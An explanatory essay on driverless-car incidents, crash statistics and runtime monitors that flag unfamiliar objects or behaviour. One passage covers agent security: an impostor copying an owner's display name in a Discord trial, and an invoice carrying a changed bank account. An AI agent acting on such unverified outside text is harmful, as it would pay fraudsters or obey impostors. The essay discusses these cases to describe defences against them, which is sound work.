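American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when children are getting on or off and its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta came to such a bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove round the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation that October. In the opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA noted that Waymo was driving about two million miles a week and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already occurred.

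Waymo vehicles were also illegally passing school buses in Austin, Texas. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email of 24 November, Topka (2025) asked Waymo about a letter from the city's school district citing 19 cases. The district wanted Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but refused to suspend service, saying it believed its recent software fixes were sufficient.

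According to recall filing 25E084, the fault came from a feature designed to keep Waymo's cars out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. The feature had caused no such trouble until a software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars waiting for a school bus then drove on to clear the way because their software determined that they might be blocking it or another priority vehicle.

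The cars recognised school buses, which had not changed, but the software now inferred the bus driver's intentions differently and treated a signal to stay stopped as a reason to move. Testing the new prediction method and the priority feature separately might not have exposed the problem, because each made sense by itself.

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while looking into a rise in cars passing stopped school buses. The company installed the fix between 5 and 17 November on all 3,067 cars that the recall would cover. According to the NHTSA filing, it knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. The 12 citations are not directly comparable with Austin's 19 cases, because a school camera can record a violation that never leads to a citation, and a car can pass a bus illegally for reasons other than this fault.

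### The question about the bus

Another reason appeared on 12 January 2026, almost two months after the fix. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on a five-lane street in Austin to pick up children. An empty oncoming Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three passenger vehicles then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"

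Another passenger vehicle passed. The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. A vehicle behind the Waymo followed it. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which gives this account, is preliminary and does not explain why the assistant answered incorrectly.

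The car did much of what a designer would want. It stopped, and its software identified the right uncertainty and sent a question that a person looking at the scene could have answered. The mistake was to treat one answer from Michigan as final. If the software still gave a high probability to active signals after the "No", it would have been safer to wait or ask someone else, because waiting a minute for a bus that turns out to be parked does little harm.

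The recall fix may have worked as intended in this case. It stopped cars from moving off in order to avoid blocking a bus, but this car moved off because a human told it there was no reason to wait. Counting the incident as a failure of the fix would confuse two different faults.

### What "a majority" means

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new query into whether the fix had been adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). "A majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified in its first investigation took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished updating the cars. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the public filing does not disclose the total number of incidents.

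The fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the periods before and after it were of very different lengths. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete. The query came about 50 weeks later, and schools were open for perhaps 36 of those weeks. Suppose there were 60 incidents (an invented total), 20 before the fix and 40 after it. Two-thirds would have come after the fix, yet the rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 1.1 per school week.

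More generally, if *s* is the share of incidents that came after the fix, then

(rate after) / (rate before) = *s*/(1 − *s*) × 9/36.

The rate went up only if *s* is above 80%. The published wording, "a majority", could mean 55% or 95%, so it is consistent with either a large improvement or a deterioration. If some of the earlier incidents happened before the faulty release, the first period was longer than nine weeks and the comparison looks worse for Waymo. If schools and journalists watched more closely once the story was known, they would have found a larger share of the later violations, and the comparison looks better for Waymo.

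Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is consistent with later software updates having helped, but citation counts also depend on how consistently each city issues them. Even a much lower rate would not show that the fix was adequate, because the fix was supposed to eliminate a specific cause. To judge whether it did, investigators need to know what caused each later incident, which the query is meant to establish.

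### Closed roads

Fire crews and highway patrols close roads for longer than the minute or so that a school bus does, and driverless cars have misread them too. Zoox issued a recall in July 2026 after one of its vehicles entered a fire scene. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and no vehicles collided.

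In each case, the people in charge had changed the rules for a stretch of road. A car that classifies a fire engine only as a large vehicle, or cones only as small obstacles, may search for a gap between them. Human drivers understand that a line of cones also closes the gaps between the cones.

California responded by shrinking the operational design domain. Excluding freeways prevents every freeway encounter, including kinds nobody has thought of. The restriction doesn't address encounters with fire scenes and police officers on city streets, where Waymo kept operating.

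### A child outside a school

In January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica struck a child who was crossing between stopped vehicles near a school. Such a child is a familiar kind of occupant of the road. Better labels would probably not have helped much, because neither a human nor a camera can identify a child hidden behind a vehicle. The outcome then depends on how far the car travels after the child comes into view.

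With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 14.5 m to stop from 25 mph, but only 6.6 m from 15 mph. (These speeds are illustrative, not those of the crash.) A company can reduce this risk by having its cars drive slowly past school queues, and children run out often enough that engineers have data for choosing the speed. Before the two Phoenix collisions, nobody had comparable data on pickups towed backwards at an angle.

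The Santa Monica crash is also the only Waymo case here in which the car hit a person. The others, which involved passing a school bus, touching a delivery robot and entering a closed freeway, injured nobody. A count of injuries would therefore leave them out, though they may reveal more about gaps in the design.

### How a low crash rate can coexist with these cases

Waymo calculated that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). With that many miles, chance could not produce a difference of this size. The 82% figure could still be somewhat too high if the human drivers faced harder roads or if the two groups reported crashes differently, but neither seems likely to account for most of the difference.

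A crash rate is a sum over all the kinds of encounter that a car has. If kind *i* occurs *f*ᵢ times per million miles and leads to an injury crash with probability *p*ᵢ, the rate is

*R* = *f*₁*p*₁ + *f*₂*p*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*p*ₙ.

A rare occupant has a tiny *f*, so even a terrible *p* hardly affects *R*. The table gives an example for 270 million miles. Apart from the mileage and the overall 82%, the numbers are invented. They are based on the assumptions that human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles and that the rare occupant appears once every 10 million miles.

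| | Injury crashes, human drivers | Injury crashes, driverless cars | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ordinary encounters | 1,079 | 185 | 83% fewer |
| 27 encounters with the rare occupant | 1 | 9 | 9 times as many |
| Total | 1,080 | 194 | 82% fewer |

The driverless cars injure someone in a third of their encounters with the rare occupant, but this changes the headline figure by only one percentage point. Someone choosing how to get home can still reasonably rely on the 82% figure because most trips consist of ordinary encounters, but it is badly misleading for the rare occupant.

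The driverless cars' advantage over human drivers also depends on how common each kind of encounter was during those miles. If the rare occupant were a new type of delivery machine that became 20 times as common, and the software stayed the same, the driverless cars would have about 365 injury crashes against 1,099 for human drivers. Their advantage would shrink from 82% to 67%.

Averaging over several years can hide a bad software release in the same way. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 18 million miles during the nine weeks of the school-bus fault, or 7% of the total. If that release had doubled the rate of injury crashes while it was in use, it would have lowered the overall advantage by only about one percentage point. To notice such a change, a company has to compare each release with the previous one and look at near misses and traffic violations as well as injuries.

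The absence of collisions in a small set of cases is also weak evidence. School officials had reported 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to St-Pierre, and none of the 25 is known to have led to a collision. If each pass independently had a probability *q* of hitting a child, the chance of 25 passes without a collision would be (1 − *q*)²⁵, which stays above 5% for any *q* up to about 11%. The true risk is surely far lower, because children are not always crossing and the cars can still brake for them, as the recall filing points out. But that conclusion rests on knowledge of how the cars work, and the 25 passes without a known collision add little support for it.

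### The missing count of encounters

Case reports have the opposite weakness. They can show that a fault exists and sometimes exactly how it works, but they rarely include the encounters in which nothing went wrong. If Waymo's cars had met 250 stopped school buses, 25 illegal passes would be a failure rate of 10%, but if they had met 25,000, the rate would be 0.1%. More case reports would not show which rate is closer to the truth.

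In a letter of 3 December 2025, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, NHTSA told Waymo to state how many times each car had "encountered a stopped school bus". It also asked when each car had requested remote help and whether the car had been inside its operational design domain. Neither the recall filing nor the November 2026 query gives the number of encounters.

Waymo can probably estimate how often its cars encounter school buses, because the cars recognise them and the company could search its logs. Searching for occupants that the software does not recognise would be much harder. A search of Uber's logs for pedestrians would have missed the woman with the bicycle in Tempe, because the software had recorded her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. To count encounters with unfamiliar occupants, a company needs people or separate software to review a sample of the recordings, including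 those in which the car noticed nothing unusual.

Cameras also affect which cases become public. The bus in Austin had several, including ones on its stop arms that photograph any vehicle that fails to stop. Nobody reviews footage from tow trucks or delivery robots for violations. The list of school-bus incidents may be longer partly because school districts were counting them, so it does not show that Waymo's cars handle school buses worse than other unusual occupants.

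A fair comparison with human drivers would also need counts of how often Waymos and human drivers each encountered a stopped bus. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers do this before it decided on the recall. But that morning's traffic is a poor sample, because investigators chose it only after a Waymo had broken the law. A better sample would be every stop that the district's cameras recorded over a term, with counts of how many Waymos and human-driven cars had the chance to pass the bus and how many of each did.

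## Detecting unfamiliar objects, unrecognised senders and broken limits

In the seconds before the Tempe crash, Uber's software kept changing its label for the woman with the bicycle, but the changes triggered no alarm. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on landing aircraft by camera, describes a monitor that raises an alarm when labels flip, objects vanish or an object has an implausible size or position. The labels in Tempe began to alternate almost four seconds before impact, and the car needed a little over two seconds to stop, so such an alarm could have come in time.

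Such a monitor checks what or who is present before any judgement of an occupant's behaviour. Other monitors of this type compare an input with the training data, compare sensed conditions with written limits, or verify who sent a message to a software agent.

### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

To find inputs unlike the training data, a monitor usually computes a single number for each input and raises an alarm when that number crosses a threshold. The cheapest source is the classifier's own confidence. If its highest probability is only 40%, the monitor flags the input. However, a classifier can be just as confident when all its raw scores are low, as with the scores 4, 1 and 0 and the scores −6, −9 and −10 in the earlier example. The *energy* score keeps the information that the probabilities lose:

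*E* = log(exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + exp(*z*₃)).

The value is about 4.1 for the first set of scores and −5.9 for the second, so a monitor that flags low values would catch the second. The monitor would still miss an unfamiliar object that produced high raw scores.

Another approach measures distance in **feature space**. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called features, and similar inputs usually get similar lists. The monitor stores the features of its training examples and measures how far a new input lies from them. The *Mahalanobis distance* allows for features that rise and fall together. Suppose two features each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the average in a straight line, but their Mahalanobis distances are about 2.1 and 8.9. The second point is much more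 unusual because a high value of one feature nearly always comes with a high value of the other.

A monitor can also use **reconstruction error**, which requires a second model that has learned to rebuild ordinary inputs. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) describes a version called Lift, Map, Detect. It hides part of an image, has a generative model fill the gap and measures the difference from the original. If the hidden part of a street scene contained an ostrich, the model would probably fill the gap with more street, and the error would be large.

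Each method needs a threshold. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) set theirs from a robot's record of ordinary observations. They scored each observation only against the others, because it would match itself perfectly. They put the threshold at the 95th percentile of these scores, so about one ordinary observation in 20 triggers an alarm by design.

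### Unknown objects on real roads

In *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) tested such scores on recordings from a car with six cameras and a lidar, a laser scanner that maps its surroundings as a cloud of points. They drove in clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather and at night. Of the 52 recordings, 33 contain objects outside the 19 classes the software knew, such as cardboard boxes, office chairs, ladders and shopping carts. The team put some of these objects on or beside the road and found others by chance. The networks trained only on data without the unknown objects, and the test routes did not overlap with the team's training routes.

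Each method then gave every lidar point a strangeness score. The table shows five of the 26 combinations of network and score. The middle column gives the chance that a random unknown point scores higher than a random known one, so guessing would give 50%.

| Network and score | Unknown point scores higher | Known points wrongly flagged when 95% of unknown points are caught |
|---|---|---|
| LIDO, based on features | 92% | 33% |
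| P3Former, "rejected by all" | 90% | 46% |
| LCPS-lidar, entropy (how evenly the probabilities are spread) | 80% | 47% |
| LCPS-lidar, "rejected by all" | 51% | 96% |
| P3Former, confidence | 26% | 99.5% |

P3Former was usually more confident about unknown points than about known ones, so using low confidence to flag unknown points worked worse than guessing. The "rejected by all" score, which is high when no known class fits, worked well with P3Former but was little better than guessing with LCPS-lidar. Developers therefore cannot assume that a score that did well in someone else's tests will work with a different network.

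The team also set a threshold for each method on one group of recordings and applied it to another. With LIDO, the best method, only 1.07% of the points that were either flagged or truly unknown were both. This implies that about 1 flagged point in 93 belonged to an unknown object. The false flags also lowered LIDO's average score for known classes, from 41% to 23%, once the software could relabel points as unknown. Adding cameras helped the networks recognise known classes in familiar scenes, but did not consistently help them find unknown objects.

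These figures probably make the problem look worse than it would be in a car. Each method processed one lidar scan at a time, whereas a working monitor could flag only clusters of points that persisted over several scans. LIDO took 68 milliseconds per scan on a powerful graphics card, so there would be time for a few scans. But the benchmark consists mostly of obstacles, and a method that detects an office chair in the road may do less well with an unfamiliar moving machine.

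### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 1 encounter in 10,000 involves something unfamiliar, and that a monitor catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among a million encounters, 100 are unfamiliar and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 ordinary encounters, which is 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%,

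or fewer than 1 in 100. In general, if a share *π* of encounters is unfamiliar, and the monitor flags a share *s* of those and a share *f* of the others, the share of alarms that are right is

*πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

Catching every unfamiliar encounter would raise the result only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Reducing false alarms has a much larger effect, as the table shows for a monitor that still catches 95% of unfamiliar encounters.

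| Ordinary encounters wrongly flagged | False alarms per million encounters | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |

A second monitor could check every alarm from the first. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's, about 47% of the alarms it confirmed would be correct, but missed encounters would rise from 5 to about 10 per million. Independence is hard to achieve because two monitors that use the same camera may both raise an alarm over the same patch of fog.

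The rates also depend on what counts as one decision. A monitor that examines ten images a second and wrongly flags 1% of them raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average. That would be intolerable if each alarm stopped the car, but might be acceptable if each one only saved a few seconds of video for engineers to review.

### Comparing the scene with a written specification

Saving useful recordings is the purpose of a monitor proposed by Saxena, Grundt and colleagues, in *Towards Runtime Detection of Novel Traffic Situations*. A car's sensors can produce around 5 gigabytes of data per second, and engineers want to keep only the parts that show something new. Experts therefore write a catalogue of known traffic situations, each expressed as a logical formula about lanes, positions and distances. While the car drives, the monitor puts the sensed values into every formula. If *σ* is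 the current situation and *TC* the catalogue, the rule is

*σ* is novel if it satisfies no formula *S* in *TC*.

The catalogue starts empty, so at first the monitor records everything. Experts then review the recordings and add formulas for situations that no longer need to be recorded. The example has three formulas for a two-lane highway, one of which describes the car in the right lane with no other car in range. The team ran the monitor in a driving simulator, first with an empty catalogue and then with these three formulas, and showed its verdicts over time. They did not measure how many novel situations it caught or how many false alarms it raised, so the test shows that the monitor runs, but not how well it would work in traffic.

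The method's main advantage is that an engineer can see exactly why a situation counted as novel. Like formal descriptions of an ODD, it is limited by its vocabulary. The example's vocabulary contains only lanes and cars, so a horse on an otherwise empty highway would count as a known situation. Experts can also make mistakes in the formulas, and the one given for the right-lane situation tests whether the car is between the edges of the left lane.

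Written limits are most useful when sensors can measure the conditions directly. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of such limits at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). In the test scenario, an air taxi must not land if its camera finds people at the landing site. The team used a six-rotor drone in place of the taxi and mannequins in place of people. They wrote down the conditions in which the person detector should work, then deliberately broke them on six of twelve flights.

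| Condition | Written limit | Test flights outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 20 to 50 m | 10, 15 and 80 m |
| Speed | Up to 10 m/s | 15 m/s |
| Camera angle | Within 10° of vertical | 45° forwards and 45° backwards |

The drone took 6,993 images, and the team labelled a random sample of 587, which contained 684 mannequins. Over all flights, the detector found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. In the images taken within the limits, it found 87%, and 96% of its detections were correct. Outside the limits, it was nearly useless. Half the test flights broke the limits on purpose, so the improvement from applying them would be smaller in normal service.

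A second monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, variety of pixel values and number of edges, and compared them with those of the training images. For the last flight, the team covered the camera with three layers of transparent tape to imitate a faulty lens. The first three measurements hardly changed, but the edge value never rose above 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 in the other images. Any threshold between those figures would have caught the fault without a false alarm. But the team found this gap by analysing the images afterwards, and it tried only one fault.

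Neither monitor checks who is on the ground. Even within the limits, the detector missed 13% of the mannequins, and a check on height or speed cannot reveal those misses. The mannequins stood on base plates, so the tests did not cover someone lying down or a child crouching. The aircraft could encounter either while flying at an approved height in perfect light. The monitors sent their results to an operator's screen and had no connection to the autopilot. Torens and colleagues leave automatic reactions to future work.

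### Verifying senders and tracing text

Unlike a car, a software agent can demand proof of identity from the occupants of its environment. On a chat platform, users log in and the platform attaches a permanent account number to each message. Ordinary software, outside the language model, looks up that number in a list of principals and their rights. It then blocks the message or passes it to the model with the sender's verified role. This check would have rejected, in any channel, the impostor in the Discord trial, who had copied only the owner's display name.

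Organisations that do not share a login system can use digital signatures to check messages. The sender's software computes a signature from the message and a secret key, and the recipient checks it with a matching public key. If anyone changes a word, the check fails. A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed the message, but that person may have stolen the key or may lack the authority to give the order.

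When the events to be detected are rare, false alarms are less of a problem for these checks than for scores that rate how strange something is. Ordinary messages from known accounts always pass, so they cause no false alarms. The false alarms come from legitimate people who are not on the list, such as a new employee or a manager writing from a private account, and an administrator can fix those by updating the list.

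When an agent also reads documents, web pages and other people's emails, its software needs to track the **provenance** of each piece of text, meaning where it came from, as well as who sent the message. Suppose Ana, who runs a company, asks an assistant to pay a supplier's invoice that gives a new bank account. The software labels Ana's message "principal" and the invoice "outside document". Before the payment goes out, the software finds that the account number came from an outside document and does not match the one on file, so it asks Ana, without needing to judge whether the invoice looks suspicious.

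The labels become harder to maintain once a language model rewrites the text. A summary may draw on everything the model has read, and nobody can reliably determine which input produced which sentence. It is cautious to give the summary the label of its least trusted input, but after opening one web page, the agent could then do very little without asking permission. Developers can reduce this problem by having one model read outside text and return only predefined types of information, such as a date or an amount, to a separate model that chooses the actions. But separation can also keep useful information from the agent, as it did when researchers split a shared assistant's conversation by task group.

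A message from a verified principal can still describe a situation unlike anything in the agent's training. Flehmig and colleagues propose two layers of monitoring. In the first, a separate detector watches each stream of data and flags unfamiliar inputs. A flag activates the second layer, which shows a human operator how the agent is responding, for example through its written reasoning. The operator then lets the agent continue, interrupts it or starts a fallback. In their example, an agent watches for leaks while a ship takes on liquid hydrogen. A pressure reading is unfamiliar, but the operator sees that the agent has recognised a possible leak and acted cautiously, so the operator doesn't need to step in.

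Flehmig and colleagues have not tested this proposal, and it assumes that other security measures deal with attackers, so it does not replace identity checks. It also depends heavily on the operator, who, with the error rates in the earlier example, would read more than 100 explanations for each one that concerned a truly unfamiliar input and might soon stop reading carefully. The explanations may also be misleading because, as Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge, a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. They recommend the method for settings where people have time to deliberate, which rules out most decisions on a road.

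### Language models that look for odd scenes

Some scenes are unusual even though every object in them is familiar. For a driverless car, examples include a stop sign printed on a billboard and traffic lights on the back of a lorry. To detect these combinations, Sinha and colleagues used language models in two stages. A small model turned a description of the scene into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a fast check compared this with embeddings of past scenes. If none were similar, a larger model assessed whether the unusual combination was dangerous.

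The team tested the fast stage on simulated driving scenes based on known failures of driverless cars. Some versions worked from a list of the objects in view, and others used CLIP, a model that makes embeddings directly from images.

| Method | Odd scenes caught | Ordinary scenes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 asked directly, from a list of objects | 74% | 19% |
| Embeddings from the smaller model Mistral, from a list of objects | 95% | 5% |
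| CLIP embeddings | 86% | 5% |
| CLIP embeddings, with past scenes only from routes that had no odd objects | 99% | 57% |

Mistral's result is the best in the table, but the simulator gave it a correct list of objects, which a real car would not have. In CLIP's last result, the stored scenes came only from other routes, and the monitor flagged more than half of the ordinary scenes because it reacted to streets that merely looked different. A company that tested the monitor only on routes in its records would have missed this problem.

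On a real drone, the fast stage flagged a keyboard on the ground, and the larger model correctly decided that the drone could still land. The fast model needed about 0.03 seconds, while GPT-4 took 19 seconds on average when it reasoned step by step. These were the models of 2024, and later work has used models that take images or video directly. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) compares one such model with an older detector that had learned what clean roads look like. The older detector marked unusual areas on a heat map, while the newer model also named the hazard and recommended an action. The comparison does not establish which finds more hazards.

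*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2025 researchers were also using language models to invent odd scenes for a simulator and test whether a system recognised them and chose a safe action. The paper's own monitor checks whether a car responded correctly to an odd scene. A vision-language model receives 2.5 seconds of video, ending before the car's decisive action, and predicts whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. The monitor then compares this prediction with what the car did. For instance, a car should drive past a stop sign on a billboard but should not drive over a fire hose at the scene of a fire.

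On 235 computer-generated clips, the monitor caught 77% of the wrong responses and wrongly flagged 12% of the correct ones. The same model, judging each clip in one step from the video alone, caught 54% and wrongly flagged 7%. The monitor was worse at catching missed hazards than needless reactions, although missing a hazard is usually the more dangerous mistake. In a variant where people had marked the best moment to cut each clip, it caught 65 of 70 needless reactions to harmless things but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard.

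The monitor took a median of 47 seconds per clip, which is too slow to warn a moving car, but it could still help engineers search through recordings. Adejumo and colleagues tried more than 30 wordings for part of its instructions and chose one using the same clips they used to score the monitor, so the scores are probably somewhat too high. The 12% false-alarm rate applies to odd scenes that the car handled correctly, and the rate in ordinary traffic is unknown.

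### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers?

Apart from the last test and the air-taxi trial's count of missed mannequins, all these tests aim to detect unfamiliar inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is the wrong target. A monitor exists to stop a model's errors from causing harm, and models often handle unfamiliar inputs correctly and make mistakes on familiar ones.

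In one example, an image classifier labelled 94% of ordinary test photos correctly. When the team doubled a brightness setting, it still got 80% right. A monitor that perfectly recognised the brightened photos would reject them all, discarding about four correct answers for every error it prevented. When the team doubled the setting again, the classifier got only 38% right, and rejecting everything would make more sense. Both sets of photos are unlike the training data, so unfamiliarity alone is not enough to decide which to reject.

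The team then simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images in 54 tests, pairing two types of neural network with 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Some sets showed new kinds of object, while others contained altered images or images designed to fool the network. Even with new kinds of object, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because those errors occurred on familiar images. It missed more with the other sets. The team also compared six real monitors, and their ranking changed when the team counted errors caught instead of unfamiliar images caught. A developer who chooses the top monitor on an ordinary benchmark could therefore install one that catches fewer errors than another would.

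Their case is even stronger when unfamiliar encounters are rare. Suppose a model is wrong in 5% of familiar encounters and in every unfamiliar one. In a million encounters, 100 of them unfamiliar, it makes about 50,000 errors on familiar occupants and 100 on unfamiliar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar occupants would catch only 0.2% of the errors.

However, a tester needs labelled examples to judge a monitor by the errors it catches, and nobody could have labelled pictures of delivery robots before delivery robots existed. A score based on known errors covers only occupants that somebody has already thought of, and a monitor tuned to those errors may miss the next new kind. Guérin and colleagues accept that a classifier is always wrong about a kind of object missing from its list. For such objects, unfamiliarity may be the only sign of the error while the agent is running.

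The two positions are compatible if developers use unfamiliarity as one warning sign and test how well it works by whether it catches errors. They can hide a known kind of occupant, such as cyclists, from both the model and the monitor, then count the errors that the monitor catches when cyclists appear. The hidden kind must be completely absent from training. When Adejumo and colleagues gave their model extra training, the monitor reached 94% accuracy on new versions of scenes from that training, but only about 74% on types of scene it had not trained on. Because developers already know about the kind of occupant they hide, this test can only estimate how the monitor would handle one they don't know about.

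Counting wrong labels can also mislead. If a car labels a horse as a cow and stops, the error does no harm. The car that hit the delivery robot in Los Angeles had correctly labelled it an "inanimate object".

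## Detecting behaviour that the agent's model does not fit

An agent can label an object correctly and still mispredict what it will do. The delivery robot in Los Angeles was an inanimate object, but it backed up and then set off again, which inanimate objects seldom do. A monitor can catch this kind of mismatch only by comparing an occupant's behaviour with the model's prediction.

### Testing a single behaviour model

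In the yielding-driver example, an agent that only ranked its behaviour types against one another became certain of a wrong one. An absolute test avoids this by checking a single model against the occupant's actions. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) develops a general version of this test. Its example is an occupant who chooses among three actions, and the model's probabilities for those actions change from step to step.

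| Step | Model's probabilities for actions 1, 2 and 3 | Observed action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 3 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.0, 0.4, 0.6 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 2 | 0.50 |

The last column shows one of their three scores, the model's probability for the observed action divided by its probability for the most likely action. The five actions average 0.47. Occupants who followed the model would average 0.81, and only about 1 in 300 of them would average 0.47 or less. These actions are therefore strong evidence against the model, even though it gave each of them a nonzero probability.

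The 1-in-300 figure comes from listing all 243 possible sequences of five actions. With 20 actions and a long history, nobody could list them all, so the test uses random samples. At each step, the software draws an action from the model and adds it to an imaginary history, *â*. The test statistic is the average difference in score between the real history *a* and the imaginary one:

*T* = (1/*t*) × Σ [*z*(first *τ* actions of *a*) − *z*(first *τ* actions of *â*)], summed over *τ* = 1 to *t*,

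where *z* is one score or the average of several. To find out what values of *T* to expect if the model is right, the software puts 50 more imaginary histories in place of the real one. It fits a skewed bell curve to the results and rejects the model if the curve's height at the real *T* is less than 1% of its peak. On an ordinary bell curve, that happens about three standard deviations from the centre.

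Albrecht and Ramamoorthy ran 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 steps each, half with the right model and half with a wrong one. The occupants' action probabilities varied at random and did not depend on what the agent did. With most combinations of scores, the test correctly judged whether the model was right at close to 100% of steps. One score did badly by itself because it compared only how often each action occurred overall, which is similar for all random behaviours.

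The test worked less well when occupants adapted to the agent. It still usually accepted correct models, but it was inconsistent at rejecting wrong ones, because it had data only on the occupant's reactions to moves the agent happened to make, as with the merging car that always waited. The test caught more of the wrong models when the agent acted at random, which a car can't do in traffic.

The near-100% figures also give little idea of how quickly a test rejects a wrong model. A test that needed 100 steps to do so would still be right at 99% of 10,000 steps, but at ten observations a second, those 100 steps would take ten seconds.

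### Trusting the model less after a surprise

An agent often has to act before it has enough evidence to reject a model. With confidence-aware prediction, it can instead rely on the model less as surprises accumulate. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, assume that a person walking to a goal usually, but not always, chooses the cheapest action. If *Q*(*u*) is the cost of action *u*, such as the extra distance it adds, the action's probability is

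*P*(*u*) = exp(−*βQ*(*u*)) / Σ exp(−*βQ*(*u*′)),

where the sum covers all available actions *u*′. (The original formula has no minus sign because its *Q* is a reward.) If *β* is large, the person almost always takes the cheapest action. If *β* is close to zero, all actions are about equally likely.

Researchers usually describe *β* as a measure of the person's rationality, but Fisac and colleagues use it to measure how well the model fits the person's behaviour. Someone who walks round a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, but a robot that has not detected the spill will predict the detour badly.

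The robot considers about ten values of *β* and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule after each action. Suppose there are only two values, 5 and 0.1, and two actions, with costs of 0 and 1. The costly action has a probability of 0.67% if *β* is 5 and 47.5% if *β* is 0.1. The robot starts with a 95% belief in 5. After it sees one costly action, its belief in the low value is

(0.05 × 0.475) / (0.05 × 0.475 + 0.95 × 0.0067) ≈ 79%.

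| Costly actions in a row | Belief in *β* = 0.1 | Forecast chance that the next action is costly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3% |
| 1 | 79% | 38% |
| 2 | 99.6% | 47% |

In a room, the forecast then spreads from a narrow path towards the goal into a broad area, and the robot keeps further away. Confidence returns more slowly than it falls, because an efficient action is only 1.9 times as likely under the high value as under the low one. After two inefficient actions, the person would have to take nine efficient ones in a row before 5 became the more likely value again. Fisac and colleagues reduce the influence of older actions by moving all the beliefs slightly towards equality between updates.

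A low *β* works as a catch-all behaviour type because it gives every listed action a reasonable probability, but it can't cover actions missing from the list. In the paper's example, the person either stands still or walks at about 1 metre per second. If the person started running, the forecast would be too narrow at any *β*, at least until the robot had corrected its estimate of the person's speed.

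The team recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them in simulations of a drone crossing the same space. They compared the adaptive method with fixed *β* values of 10 and 0.05. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three methods did about equally well. When people avoided a spill that the drone did not know about, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance. It also reached its goal faster than the other two, which both came closer to the person. In the last test, people went to two known goals and then to an unknown one. All three methods kept similar distances from people, but the adaptive drone was several seconds faster.

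The team also flew a real drone around a person, but only as a demonstration. The comparisons used recordings of one person at a time, who could not react to the drone.

*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach with a wheeled robot and up to five people in a real room. The software made about 125 forecasts a second for one person and 11 for five people. At first, the forecasts for several people filled most of the free space, which made the robot too cautious, so the team added an assumption that people standing still would not suddenly move fast. This freed up space, but someone could break the assumption by darting forward. The team saw some near misses, which they attributed to tracking errors and to people not fitting the model.

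### Error margins based on past mistakes

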